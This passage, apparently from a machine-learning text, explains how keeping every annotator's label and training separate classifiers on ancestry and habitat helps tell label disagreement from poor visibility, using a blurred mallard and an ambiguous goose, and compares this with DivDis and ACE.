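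Keeping every annotator's label, instead of only the majority's, would let a developer distinguish disagreement from poor visibility. Training one classifier on ancestry and another on habitat would also help make this distinction. Both classifiers would be unsure about the blurred mallard, but they could each be confident of a different answer for the goose. That conflict is a useful reason to ask a person, as with the disagreeing heads of DivDis and ACE, but here the person has to decide whether to count the goose, not just recall a fact. A study of how waterfowl evolved should include it, while a survey of wetland wildlife might well leave it out.
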